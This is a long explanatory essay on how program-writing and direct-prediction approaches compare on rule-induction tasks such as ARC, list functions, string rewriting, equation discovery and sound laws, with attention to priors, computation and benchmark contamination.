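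Neither method is clearly better overall, but they solve mostly different puzzles. The combined system solves only puzzles that at least one of the models can solve, so in the first row, both models can solve at most 11.1 + 13.5 − 19.5 = 5.1% of the puzzles. The program writer and the grid predictor therefore each missed more than half of the puzzles the other solved.

Different random starts alone could lead two networks to solve somewhat different puzzles. To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind of network. Copies that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as one another, as did copies that drew grids, but there was no such agreement between the two kinds.

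The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The grid predictor trained on 100,000 examples that the program writer did not use, so the comparison is no longer exactly matched. The overlap between the puzzles they solved may also have grown. By the same subtraction, the overlap in the last row could be as high as 24 points, or almost two-thirds of the puzzles that the program writer solved.

Li and colleagues also cite a test-time-training system by Akyürek and colleagues that scored 47.1% without Li's models and 61.9% with them. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that test-time training cannot fully replace program writing. But the higher score used their grid predictor as well as their program writer, so it's unclear how much the programs contributed.

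### Why the two methods solve different puzzles

In theory, the two methods should agree, because both aim to approximate the Bayesian prediction, in which an output's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the rules that produce it. A program writer estimates this sum by sampling programs and running them, while a grid predictor has to learn the result directly. As Li and colleagues point out, two sufficiently flexible networks with unlimited training data should converge on the same answers. Any differences must therefore come from what each network learns easily from limited data.

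The kinds of puzzle each model solved support this explanation. Li and colleagues tested both on ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles that each illustrate a single idea. The program writer did best on ideas such as counting. The grid predictor was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, and it also did better on ConceptARC overall. Code makes it easy to combine operations, but these puzzles never require a solver to combine several ideas, which is how Li and colleagues explain the overall result.

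This result contradicts earlier work by Devlin and colleagues, who introduced RobustFill in 2017 and, according to Li and colleagues, found program inference better than direct prediction. Li and colleagues suggest the results differ because ARC covers a wider range of functions. This is plausible, since RobustFill's text transformations follow exact rules, such as "take the last word", that suit a program and require no judgement about shapes. The result from Li and colleagues also contradicts the view of Jack Cole's team, then the leading ARC competitors, who favoured direct prediction with test-time training.

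Both of Li and colleagues' models learned from puzzles that Python programs had generated, so every training puzzle had a solution in code. If anything, this should favour program writing, which makes the grid predictor's success on perceptual puzzles more convincing.

### Asking one model for labels or for programs

Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-5-Thinking examples of a hidden rule and asked it either to label new inputs or to write a program for the rule. For labeling, the prompt contained all 200 examples. For programs, they used LLM-PV, which puts 100 examples in the prompt and uses the other 100 to choose among up to five candidate programs. They tested both tasks with and without tools for running code.

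| Task | Labels, no tools | Labels, with tools | Programs, no tools | Programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 47% | 79% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Parity of the first half | 66% | 88% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 79% | 91% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Contains a fixed pattern (first pattern) | 55% | 51% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Contains a fixed pattern (second pattern) | 41% | 51% | 64.7% | 100% |
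| Are two types of bracket balanced? | 57% | 59% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 55% | 62% | 52.9% | 100% |

With tools, asking the model for a program worked better than asking for the answer directly on every task in the table, often by a wide margin. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the form of the output matters, because the model had tools in both cases.

Without tools, however, the results are mixed. Writing programs worked better on patterns and brackets, but predicting labels directly worked better on palindromes and the parity of the first half. The label scores are all whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 test inputs per task, so small differences mean little, but the 29-point gap on palindromes is too large to dismiss. Writing a program without being able to run it is therefore not reliably better than giving the answer directly.

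Even the results with tools have another possible explanation. A model asked for labels could have used its tools to find the rule and then applied it. If it found the ten hidden bits on a fraction p of its attempts and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be p + (1 − p)/2, so a score of 79% would correspond to p = 58%. On this reading, the model often did infer the rule, but the request for labels made it less likely to keep searching until it had a rule that worked. When a model is asked for a program, one successful search is also enough for all the test inputs.

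### Writing, testing and sampling

LLM-PV differs from direct prediction in at least three ways: it writes a rule, tests it, and produces several candidates. Singhal and colleagues' results with and without tools show that testing during the search matters a great deal, since the system chose among up to five candidates in both conditions. They did not vary the number of candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how much choosing among several contributed.

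Li and colleagues provide better evidence about sampling. Their program-writing model solved 14% of the public evaluation puzzles when it sampled 384 programs per puzzle, and 38% when it sampled 20,000. On the competition's private puzzles, they had only enough computing time for the smaller number. Programs solved 4% of those puzzles and directly predicted grids solved 18%. Combining the two solved 19%, so program writing added almost nothing to direct prediction when computing time was short.

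Sampling and testing depend on each other. If one in 1,000 of a model's programs is correct for some puzzle, 384 samples have a 32% chance of including a correct one, and 20,000 samples almost certainly will. But only about 20 of those 20,000 programs would be correct, and finding them requires a test. The test doesn't help if the model never writes a correct program.

A model that predicts the answer directly can also use the demonstrations to improve its predictions, through test-time training. In Li and colleagues' largest experiment, this raised the grid predictor's score from 29.1% to 39.3%, slightly above the program writer's. A comparison therefore overstates the advantage of writing a rule if it tests the programs but gives the grid predictor only one pass through the network.

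The rule can also be written in English. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system in which Grok-4 writes 30 sets of English instructions for a puzzle. If none reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, the system revises the best five separately, then writes five more based on a pool of the best. The system still samples candidate rules and tests them on the demonstrations, but it can't execute English instructions exactly, as it could with code.

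The difference is larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself. With the same weights, it scored 95.35% in a system that has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test that program against earlier moves, and use it to plan.

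But other features of the system also helped. It replayed games it had scored below 80 on, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large gain for the same model from keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. Tripling 13.33% would give 40%, so better memory could explain a good part of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

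It can also be hard to tell whether a recent model predicts the answer directly. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's observation that GPT-6 Astra keeps a compact symbolic description of each game, including the lengths of mechanisms and the effects of controls. So a model that returns only a move or a grid may have written down the rule before answering. Li and colleagues' grid predictor could not do this, which is one reason their comparison is still useful despite its age.

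### Combining AlexNot with NVARC

If the two approaches make different mistakes, a system that uses both should do better than either alone. Case and Danger tried this by combining AlexNot, their program search without a neural network, with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC competition. The combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot takes less than five minutes for all 240 competition puzzles, which leaves nearly all the available time for NVARC.

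Separately, AlexNot scored 13.33% and NVARC 24.03%. If these scores had held on the leaderboard's puzzles, the combination would have scored between 24.03%, if AlexNot solved no puzzles that NVARC missed, and 37.36%, if the two systems solved no puzzles in common. The actual score is slightly above the middle of this range, which suggests that NVARC missed a little over half of the puzzles that AlexNot solved. This estimate is rough because the three scores come from different sets of puzzles.

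The result is good evidence that combining unlike systems can help, but it is weaker evidence about why than Li and colleagues' experiment, because AlexNot and NVARC differ in almost every respect, including their built-in knowledge and training data. A strong solver also may not need both methods, even if their errors are complementary. The small network trained from scratch that Faisal describes scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, more than the combination.

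### Rules that suit one method badly

A program is a poor representation when the rule depends on many weak cues. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to colour horizontal shapes blue and vertical shapes red. A program might draw the smallest box around each shape and compare the box's width with its height. But the box around a long horizontal bar with one thin spike may be square, though most people would still call the shape horizontal. Adding conditions for spikes and then curves soon makes the program long and hard for a search to find. A network that has seen many shapes can weigh these cues without a definition of "horizontal".

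Programs can still be competitive when a rule is only approximate. Singhal and colleagues also tried LLM-PV on five ordinary tables of data, including one for predicting people's incomes. It had the best accuracy on one table and came within two points of the best conventional method on each of the others, but it lacked the large advantage it had on exact rules.

Direct prediction has trouble with long outputs and exact repetition, because small errors accumulate. A network that gets each cell of a grid right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, would get a whole 10-by-10 grid right 90% of the time, but a 30-by-30 grid only 41% of the time. A correct program fills in 900 cells as reliably as 100. It can also repeat an operation more times than in any example, which Lake and Baroni's networks mostly failed to do on SCAN.

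Many puzzles, such as "count the horizontal shapes", involve both kinds of rule. For these, Li and colleagues suggest writing programs whose basic operations are neural networks. A network could identify the horizontal shapes, and ordinary code could count them. They note that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use one model and one set of new puzzles, and give every condition the same total amount of computation. The conditions would add one step at a time:

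| Condition | Added step |
|---|---|
| Give the answer with no written reasoning | None |
| State the rule in English, then give the answer | Writing a rule |
| Write one program and run it only on the test input | Exact execution |
| Write one program, run it on the demonstrations and revise it | Testing |
| Write many programs, test them all and take a vote | Sampling |

The experiment would also need conditions that give direct prediction test-time training and voting over augmented inputs, so that it could make full use of the demonstrations. The puzzles should vary output length independently of how exact the rule is. Otherwise, a program's advantage on long grids could look like an advantage on precise rules.

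If programs did better even without testing, especially on long outputs, the advantage would come from the representation itself. It would come mainly from checking if programs did better only once the system could test them. Singhal and colleagues' results without tools make this second outcome more likely for short yes-or-no answers, but programs could well do better even without testing when the output is a grid of 900 cells. Repeating the experiment with more and more training data would also test the prediction that the two methods eventually converge.

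## How much of the gap is knowledge supplied in advance

Learners given the same examples may still differ in what they knew beforehand. Muggleton's DeepLog learned to reverse a word from one example, but it drew on a library that he had built up over 57 earlier problems. In Singhal and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-Thinking and the small networks trained from scratch had the same 200 examples, but GPT-5-Thinking had already trained on a vast amount of text and code. "Few examples" refers only to examples of the task at hand. Part of the gap between program search and neural networks may therefore come from differences in prior knowledge, and researchers disagree about how to count that knowledge.

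### Forms of prior knowledge

| Form | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked primitives | MPL's operations for revising programs | 8 metaprimitives |
| Network design | CompressARC's specialised layers | Hard to count |
| Pretraining | Text and code read by a large language model | Trillions of words |
| Meta-learning episodes | Lake and Baroni's invented languages | 100,000 |
| Synthetic puzzles | Li and colleagues' ARC-style puzzles | Up to 400,000 |
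| Augmentation | Rotated and recoloured copies of a puzzle | Up to 2.9 million per puzzle |
| Human experience | Language, objects, games, diagrams | 10 to 100 million words, plus everything else |

Designers can supply knowledge through training data as well as code. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes several sources of extra ARC data, including ReARC, which has a generator for each of the 400 public training puzzles. A generator that produces correct new examples of a puzzle must contain the puzzle's rule, so a network trained on its output receives hand-written knowledge. Augmentation also supplies knowledge, because its designer decides which changes to a puzzle to allow.

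People also start with more than the examples. Griffiths and colleagues note that babies seem inclined to track objects and look for causes. ARC accounts for this by using only rules based on core knowledge, but adult solvers have also had decades of practice with patterns and diagrams.

Earlier practice helps more when it closely resembles the new task. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model on 128 list functions and tested it on 60 others. The model gave the correct output 40% of the time, compared with 6% when the training outputs were random, so most of the gain came from practice at inferring rules rather than from learning how to format an answer. On ARC, where every puzzle has its own rule, training on 200 other puzzles raised accuracy only from 3% to 5%.

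### What one primitive is worth

The doubling rule shows how much a single primitive can contribute. In Rule and colleagues' language, the program for it has about 14 symbols. Suppose the language has 64 symbols and its designer adds one more, "duplicate", which repeats every element of a list. The program then shortens to two symbols: "duplicate" and the name of the input.

| | Without "duplicate" | With "duplicate" |
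|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 14 symbols | 2 symbols |
| Number of programs of that length | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 4,225 |
| Time to test them all at a million a second | 600 billion years | 4 milliseconds |
| Examples that guarantee an error of at most 10% | About 670 | About 135 |

The last row uses Singhal and colleagues' bound for short programs, at 95% confidence. The second system differs only in that its designer had already written the doubling rule into the language, but this makes it look like a much better learner when judged by examples alone.

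In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed a way to charge a system for such help. Let H(solution) be the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Let H(solution | system) be the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can use everything the system contains at the start. The system's priors for that task are then

(H(solution) − H(solution | system)) / H(solution)

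With 64 symbols to choose from, each symbol takes 6 bits, so the doubling program takes 84 bits. With "duplicate" it takes about 12. The system's priors are (84 − 12)/84, or 86%, which means that it started with most of the solution. (Lengths in one small language are only a stand-in here, since no general procedure can find the shortest possible program.)

Chollet defines experience in the same units, as the relevant new information a system receives during training. His measure of intelligence rewards skill on tasks that are hard to generalise to, and divides this by the sum of priors and experience. A designer therefore can't improve a system's rating just by moving information from the examples into the primitives.

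The measure counts only relevant knowledge, so useless symbols do not add to it. If the language had 1,000 symbols, nearly all of them useless for lists, the two-symbol program would take about 20 bits and the priors would be 76%. By the same reasoning, a language model's priors should include only the knowledge that shortens the solution to the task, which gives pretraining a far lower figure than counting every word the model has read. However, nobody can calculate that figure for a large language model. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

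### What six ARC systems started with

The priors are easier to list than to measure. In the table below, "outside data" means data other than the puzzle being solved, and "not reported" means that the published summaries and news reports of a system omit the detail. The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| System | Hand-written knowledge | Outside data | Computation at test time | ARC-AGI-2 score |
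|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Pattern-matchers for core-knowledge ideas | None | 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle | 13.33% |
| CompressARC | Layers designed for grids and their symmetries | None | On ARC-AGI-1, about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card | 4% |
| mvakde's transformer | Grid coordinates, augmentation | Other ARC puzzles | On ARC-AGI-1, 1.5 hours in total on one graphics card | 7% |
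| NVARC | Augmentation | Pretrained language model, synthetic puzzles | $0.20 per puzzle | 24.03% |
| Frieder's agents | Workflow for the agents and refiner | Pretrained language model (amount of text not reported) | About 3 minutes per puzzle on four graphics cards | 87.22% |
| Chen's 2026 winner | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 91.25% |

The costs in the table are not comparable. mvakde's 67 cents covers the whole ARC-AGI-1 run, including all of the network's training, because the weights start at random. NVARC's 20 cents per puzzle leaves out the cost of pretraining its language model and generating its synthetic puzzles. AlexNot's tiny running cost leaves out the time people spent writing its pattern-matchers.

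The two systems known to use a pretrained language model score higher than the three that do not. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) say that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%, and that this confirms that reasoning is still "knowledge-bound". The winners' success shows that the synthetic data was useful, but not that it was necessary. AlexNot reached over half of NVARC's score without any, though it was tested on public puzzles.

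These systems also differ in ways other than knowledge. Chollet and colleagues report that a procedure from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The weights were the same, so the extra 23 points came from repeated attempts and checking, together with any knowledge of ARC that Poetiq built into the procedure.

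### Stated rules and observed examples

In some studies, the researchers give the program writer an even larger head start by telling it the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simulated software project. The project's state includes its backlog, its bugs and its "debt" from hasty work. At each step, one rule adds a number of new bugs equal to a quarter of the debt, rounded down.

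A language model with 7 billion weights first wrote a program from a plain-English statement of the rules. It then had to write one from 1,000 observed transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. A small neural network and a program that looked up the most similar stored transition were given the same data. Every method was tested on ordinary states and on states with values ten times as large.

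| Method | Information supplied | Ordinary values | Values ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by a language model | Stated rules | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Program written by a language model | Observed transitions | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Neural network trained from scratch | Observed transitions | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Lookup of the most similar transition | Observed transitions | 0.17 | 0.00 |

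Without the stated rules, the program's lead over the neural network shrank from 60 points to 3 on ordinary, familiar values and from 100 points to 43 on larger, unfamiliar ones. The rules therefore account for nearly all of the lead on ordinary values, but only a little over half of it on larger ones. The program still leads on larger values because a program that adds two numbers works for numbers of any size.

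Stronger generators did not close the gap between 1.00 and 0.43. A model with 20 billion weights also scored 0.43, and one with 30 billion scored 0.33. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the transitions do not contain enough information. They collected the transitions by taking random actions, which rarely build up enough debt to reveal how it affects bugs. Increasing the number of transitions from 100 to 1,000 added almost no new cases.

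This explanation is probably partly right, but it can't be complete. The 30-billion-weight model's program reproduced only about 90% of the transitions it had been given, and the other programs reproduced fewer. A better search would have rejected all of these programs using the same data. The study also covers one small simulated world and models that run on a laptop, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

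In what Schwoebel and colleagues call a comparison on equal information, both models received the same transitions but had different prior knowledge. The language model had been pretrained on text and code, while the neural network started from random weights. The result on larger values could therefore be due to writing programs, pretraining, or both.

McCoy and Griffiths's work on formal languages comes closer to equalizing prior knowledge. Training the LSTM on other formal languages first removed most of its tenfold disadvantage against a symbolic learner, so most of the measured gap on that task came from a difference in prior knowledge.

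### Models that already know the benchmark

Prior knowledge is especially hard to account for when it concerns the test itself. ARC's software stores each grid as digits from 0 to 9, and human solvers see each digit as a colour. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and described 6 as magenta, matching the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

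Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether the material was included deliberately, and ARC Prize says it is not sure how much the knowledge helps. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising their answers. But if the private puzzles are very similar to the public ones, a model that has trained heavily on public puzzles will still have an advantage.

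Some of this training is legitimate, because the Foundation publishes training puzzles partly so that systems can learn core knowledge from them. Nearly every network discussed here has used them. The training becomes a problem when people read the score as a measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar rules.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a simple way to estimate the effect. The researchers replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks and other symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, but kept the puzzles and their rules the same. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation puzzles.

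| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The score fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 6 to 10 points on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and suggest that the model has overfitted to the usual digits. Alternatively, language models may handle grids of digits better than grids of punctuation, whether or not they have seen ARC. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 no longer means green, would help separate the two explanations. Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in an encoding it had probably never seen used for them.

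Hiding a benchmark's name offers only limited protection against models recognising it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 without telling them the names of the benchmark or the games. Some of the models came out after the games became public, and could have recognised a game from its appearance or from how it responded to moves. The paper therefore treats near-perfect scores as evidence about the public games only. The same caution applies to the 95.35% that Zeng and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.6 Sol. But recognition alone is unlikely to explain the improvement from 13.33%, because both scores came from the same weights.

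### Hand-made languages and pretraining

Critics of program search say that a domain-specific language builds in the answer. In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) explain that Python can express a solution to every ARC puzzle, but many of these solutions are long and therefore hard to find. A specialised language makes them short, but languages that cover all the existing puzzles are enormous and may still fail on new ones. A language that grows with every puzzle its designer studies comes to resemble a list of answers. MPL failed on functions that suited none of its metaprimitives, which supports this criticism.

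Defenders of program search can reply that pretraining also supplies knowledge in advance, on a much larger scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that ARC's designers excluded language to test reasoning without memorised patterns. A solver pretrained on huge amounts of Python, including common ways of handling grids, brings such patterns back in. A hand-made language is at least short enough for other researchers to read, and they can remove one primitive at a time to find out what it contributes, which nobody can do with trillions of words of pretraining data.

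Both criticisms are fair, but neither shows that a system has learned nothing. A primitive such as "first element" is useful for thousands of functions that its designer never considered, while "duplicate" nearly solves one task by itself. The important question is how specific the knowledge is to the test. Broad pretraining is defensible because most of the text has nothing to do with grid puzzles, and the same training serves every task the model performs. It is less defensible if the training data includes thousands of ARC puzzles and their solutions.

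### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison are a shared set of tasks, a level of skill that every system can reach, and similar priors, listed explicitly. The better learner is then the one that needs the least experience to reach that level. For rule induction, a practical version would fix the following:

- **Tasks:** new rules, written after the developers have frozen every system, including its primitives.
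- **Information:** the same examples for every system, with no statement of the rules for some and not others.
- **Encoding:** several arbitrary encodings of each task, so that familiarity with one of them gives little advantage.
- **Computation:** the same budget at test time, with the cost of earlier training reported separately.
- **Surrounding software:** the same tools, memory and number of attempts.

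The software used to run a model can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software, at a cost of $26,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. The article's title overstates the software's role, since the model achieved most of that score with the standard software, but a comparison that let each developer choose the software could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

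Similar priors are much harder to arrange, especially between people and machines. Griffiths and colleagues call for "species-fair" tests, which compare the two on roughly equal terms and use tasks unlike those in a language model's training data. Even then, final accuracy does not show which capability produced a success, as *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues.

A more workable approach is to change one system's prior knowledge and keep everything else the same. Researchers could pretrain the same network with and without code, or with and without ARC puzzles, and count how many examples each version needs to learn a new rule. They could do the same for program search by using primitives written by someone who has never seen the tasks. If the two methods then needed similar numbers of examples, knowledge would explain most of the gap. If program search still needed far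 fewer, the difference would have to come from how each method learns.

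## Whether the results hold beyond small, structured tasks

Even if researchers equalised prior knowledge, experiments on list functions might reveal little about medicine or economics. The tasks described so far have four advantages that most problems lack:

- The examples contain no errors.
- A short rule accounts for all of them exactly.
- The inputs are clean symbols, so the learner does not have to work out what it is looking at.
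- Testing a candidate rule takes a fraction of a second.

A doctor who wants to use data from a few patients to predict which others will respond to a drug has none of these advantages. Some of the measurements will be wrong, and probably no short rule fits every patient. Part of the evidence may be in scans, and a proper test of a hypothesis can take years.

Better models and more computing may gradually overcome these difficulties. But program search and its neural relatives may succeed because of the four advantages and lose their lead without them. Several studies remove one or two of these advantages, so their results can show which matter most.

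### String rules with a larger search space

A short, exact rule can still be hard to find among many candidates. In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested language models on functions that rewrite strings of letters. The functions came from the lowest level of a formal complexity hierarchy, where what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and a fixed number of its neighbours.

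Each function is a set of rules such as "after an a, change a to b". The benchmark has three classes of function, which differ in where the neighbouring letters come from. The table shows what the same kind of rule does to the string aaaa in each class.

| Class | Condition for changing a to b | Result for aaaa |
|---|---|---|
| Input strictly local | The letter before it in the input is a | abbb |
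| Left output strictly local | The letter before it in the output is a | abab |
| Right output strictly local | The letter after it in the output is a | baba |

In the second row, the first a stays, so the next one becomes b. The third a follows a b in the output, so it stays.

Known algorithms can quickly recover functions in all three classes from a moderate number of examples. For the input class, the outputs for all strings up to the length of the window are enough. The window is the letter itself plus the neighbours that matter. With four letters and a window of four, there are 340 strings. Hua and colleagues gave the models twice the necessary number of examples and told them the class, the window and the alphabet.

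The table gives results for functions with three rules. Each percentage of correct rules is an average over ten functions, and the last column counts the functions for which the model's rules reproduced every example.

| Model | Correct rules found, input class | Left output class | Right output class | Functions that fit all examples (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73% | 67% | 63% | 5 |
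| o1-mini | 37% | 43% | 27% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 23% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 17% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

OpenAI's o3-mini found most of the rules but rarely a complete set, and one missing or extra rule is enough to make some of the outputs wrong. But with five letters, a window of five and five rules, it found only 10% to 20% of the rules and never reproduced all the examples. Widening the window lowered the models' performance more than enlarging the alphabet did.

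The search is small for a computer. Hua and colleagues' formula gives about 2.8 million ways to choose the three contexts in which a letter changes. Each change can produce one of the three other letters or delete the letter, so there are about 177 million candidate functions. A program that tests a million functions a second could try them all in three minutes.

InductionBench required models to find the rules by written reasoning, without running code. Under the same restriction, GPT-5-Thinking did no better than guessing on ten hidden bits, but it scored 100% once it had tools, so the InductionBench scores probably reflect the restriction more than the models' ability to induce rules. The scores also come from models from 2024 and early 2025, whereas a coding agent of late 2026 could write one of the known learning algorithms. Hua and colleagues anticipated this and made a version that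 conceals the function class and the window. They also added a class of functions that has no known reliable learning algorithm, which would be a much better test for current models.

They also found that the models reproduced the examples less often when given more of them, although extra examples can only narrow down the rule. This result is harder to attribute to a lack of tools. Willkomm and colleagues saw a similar decline in a small meta-trained transformer. Reproducing a longer list in full is harder, and longer prompts may also have degraded the models' performance, but neither problem would affect a program search.

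### What errors in the examples change

In their guarantee for short programs, Singhal and colleagues assume that some program gives the right answer on every input. The learner can then reject a candidate after a single mistake. If the labels contain errors, even the true rule disagrees with some of the examples, so the learner has to compare candidates' error rates instead.

This takes far more data, because chance differences between error rates shrink only with the square root of the number of examples. For a 20-symbol program in a language of 64 symbols, fitting about 930 examples without error guaranteed an error rate of at most 10%. Without the assumption of a perfect program, the standard bound requires roughly 19,000 examples, about twenty times as many, to come within 10 percentage points of the best program of that length. Both figures describe the worst case.

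Wrong labels can also make the fastest algorithms fail. To find ten hidden bits among 100, Gaussian elimination needs about 110 correct labels. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 110 are correct is about 1 in 280. At a 20% error rate, that chance falls to about 1 in 46 billion.

With 200 examples and a fifth of the labels wrong, an exhaustive search would still usually find the right subset, because the right subset agrees with about 160 labels and the best of the 17 trillion wrong ones agrees with about 150. But no method as fast as Gaussian elimination is known for noisy labels in general, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the difficulty of this problem. GPT-5-Thinking's perfect score on hidden bits relied on Gaussian elimination, so it would probably drop if many labels were wrong.

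Singhal and colleagues also tested LLM-PV on ordinary tables of data, where there may be no exact rule to find. For example, no program can perfectly predict a person's income from their age, education and occupation. In predicting income, LLM-PV's programs reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a standard learner.

One would expect a result this close if program writing does much better on other tasks because those tasks have exact rules. LLM-PV still has the advantage that people can read its programs.

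### Recovering equations from measurements

Physical measurements also contain errors, but a short law often lies behind them. For example, a population x in a limited space may grow at the rate

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/K)

where K is the largest population the space can support and r is the growth rate when the population is small. A learner that has only a few counts of the population must find both the form of the equation and the values of r and K.

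Small measurement errors matter a great deal here because the equation describes a rate of change. If each measurement is off by about 0.01 and the measurements are 0.1 seconds apart, the difference between two neighbouring measurements is off by about 0.014, and the estimated rate by about 0.14 per second. A complicated equation can fit these errors closely and so predict badly.

AlexNot's method of weighing errors against complexity gives some protection against this. Case and Danger applied it to differential equations in AlexNot-ODE, which rediscovered real equations from physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy series of measurements. So the method that solved some ARC puzzles without a neural network also works on a quite different kind of data, and does not need exact examples.

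However, rediscovering a known equation is easier than finding a new one. The researchers knew what a correct answer would look like when they built and tested the system, and the equations are famous partly because they are short. A scientist with new data does not know whether a short equation exists. The system's practical value would depend on how often it returned a wrong equation in such cases.

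Language models pose a further problem because their training data includes the famous equations. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues designed LLM-SRBench (2025) to prevent models from reproducing equations from memory. Some of its 239 problems rearrange a known physical law into an unfamiliar form, and others add invented terms to a scientific model. The best system in the original tests recovered a mathematically equivalent equation on 31.5% of problems. The systems tested ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the score is a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can do. But it suggests that results on textbook equations had overstated how well such systems find new ones.

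### Sound changes and word forms

Natural languages have rules that nobody designed for a benchmark. In German, *Hund* ("dog") ends in a t sound, but the plural *Hunde* has a d sound. At least two explanations fit this pair. Speakers may store the word with a d and change d to t at the end of a word, or store it with a t and change t to d before a vowel. The adjective *bunt* ("colourful") rules out the second explanation, because its form *bunte* keeps the t before a vowel.

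The rule "change d to t at the end of a word" has much the same form as a rule in InductionBench. But the learner observes only a word's pronunciations, never its stored form, so it has to infer the rule's input along with the rule itself. In a list-function task, the learner is given both the input and the output.

In 2022, Kevin Ellis and colleagues used program search on this problem. Their system took related word forms and their meanings, and searched for stems, endings and an ordered list of sound rules that together described the data compactly. They tested it on 70 datasets from 58 languages. Some of the resulting grammars came close to ones linguists had proposed, and the system could also learn new rules from one or a few examples.

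This is among the best evidence that program search can find rules outside artificial tasks. The languages are real and differ widely, and the rules interact. But most of the data came from textbook exercises, where an author has already transcribed the sounds, chosen informative words and left out most exceptions. A field linguist would have to do that work before running the search.

Language models can also propose such rules. Atharva Naik and colleagues (2025) studied sound laws, the ordered changes that turn the words of an ancestral language into those of its descendants. They had a language model write the changes as a program, then ran the program on the words. Their fine-tuned open model had a 6% higher pass rate than the next-best model, with a third as many weights. Prior knowledge matters here, as it does on ARC. They trained the model on synthetic examples and compared ways of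 generating them that built in different amounts of linguistic knowledge.

### Games without instructions

In all these tasks, someone else collects the examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 the solver must collect its own and can learn what an action does only by trying it. Zeng and colleagues report that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal.

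Choosing one's own examples can make learning much faster. If 1,000 rules are still possible, and the player can always find an action for which half the rules predict one result and half another, ten actions will leave about one rule. Random actions may never reach the situation that distinguishes the last two candidates, and Schwoebel and colleagues' random data had this weakness in their simulated software project.

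ARC Prize says the games test four abilities: exploring, modelling how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it. Only modelling is rule induction of the kind the earlier tasks test, although exploration supplies the examples for it and the goal is also a kind of hidden rule.

The official score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. Scoring 100% requires completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. People can solve all the games but often waste moves, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. A model can therefore score well below 100% and still play more efficiently than most people.

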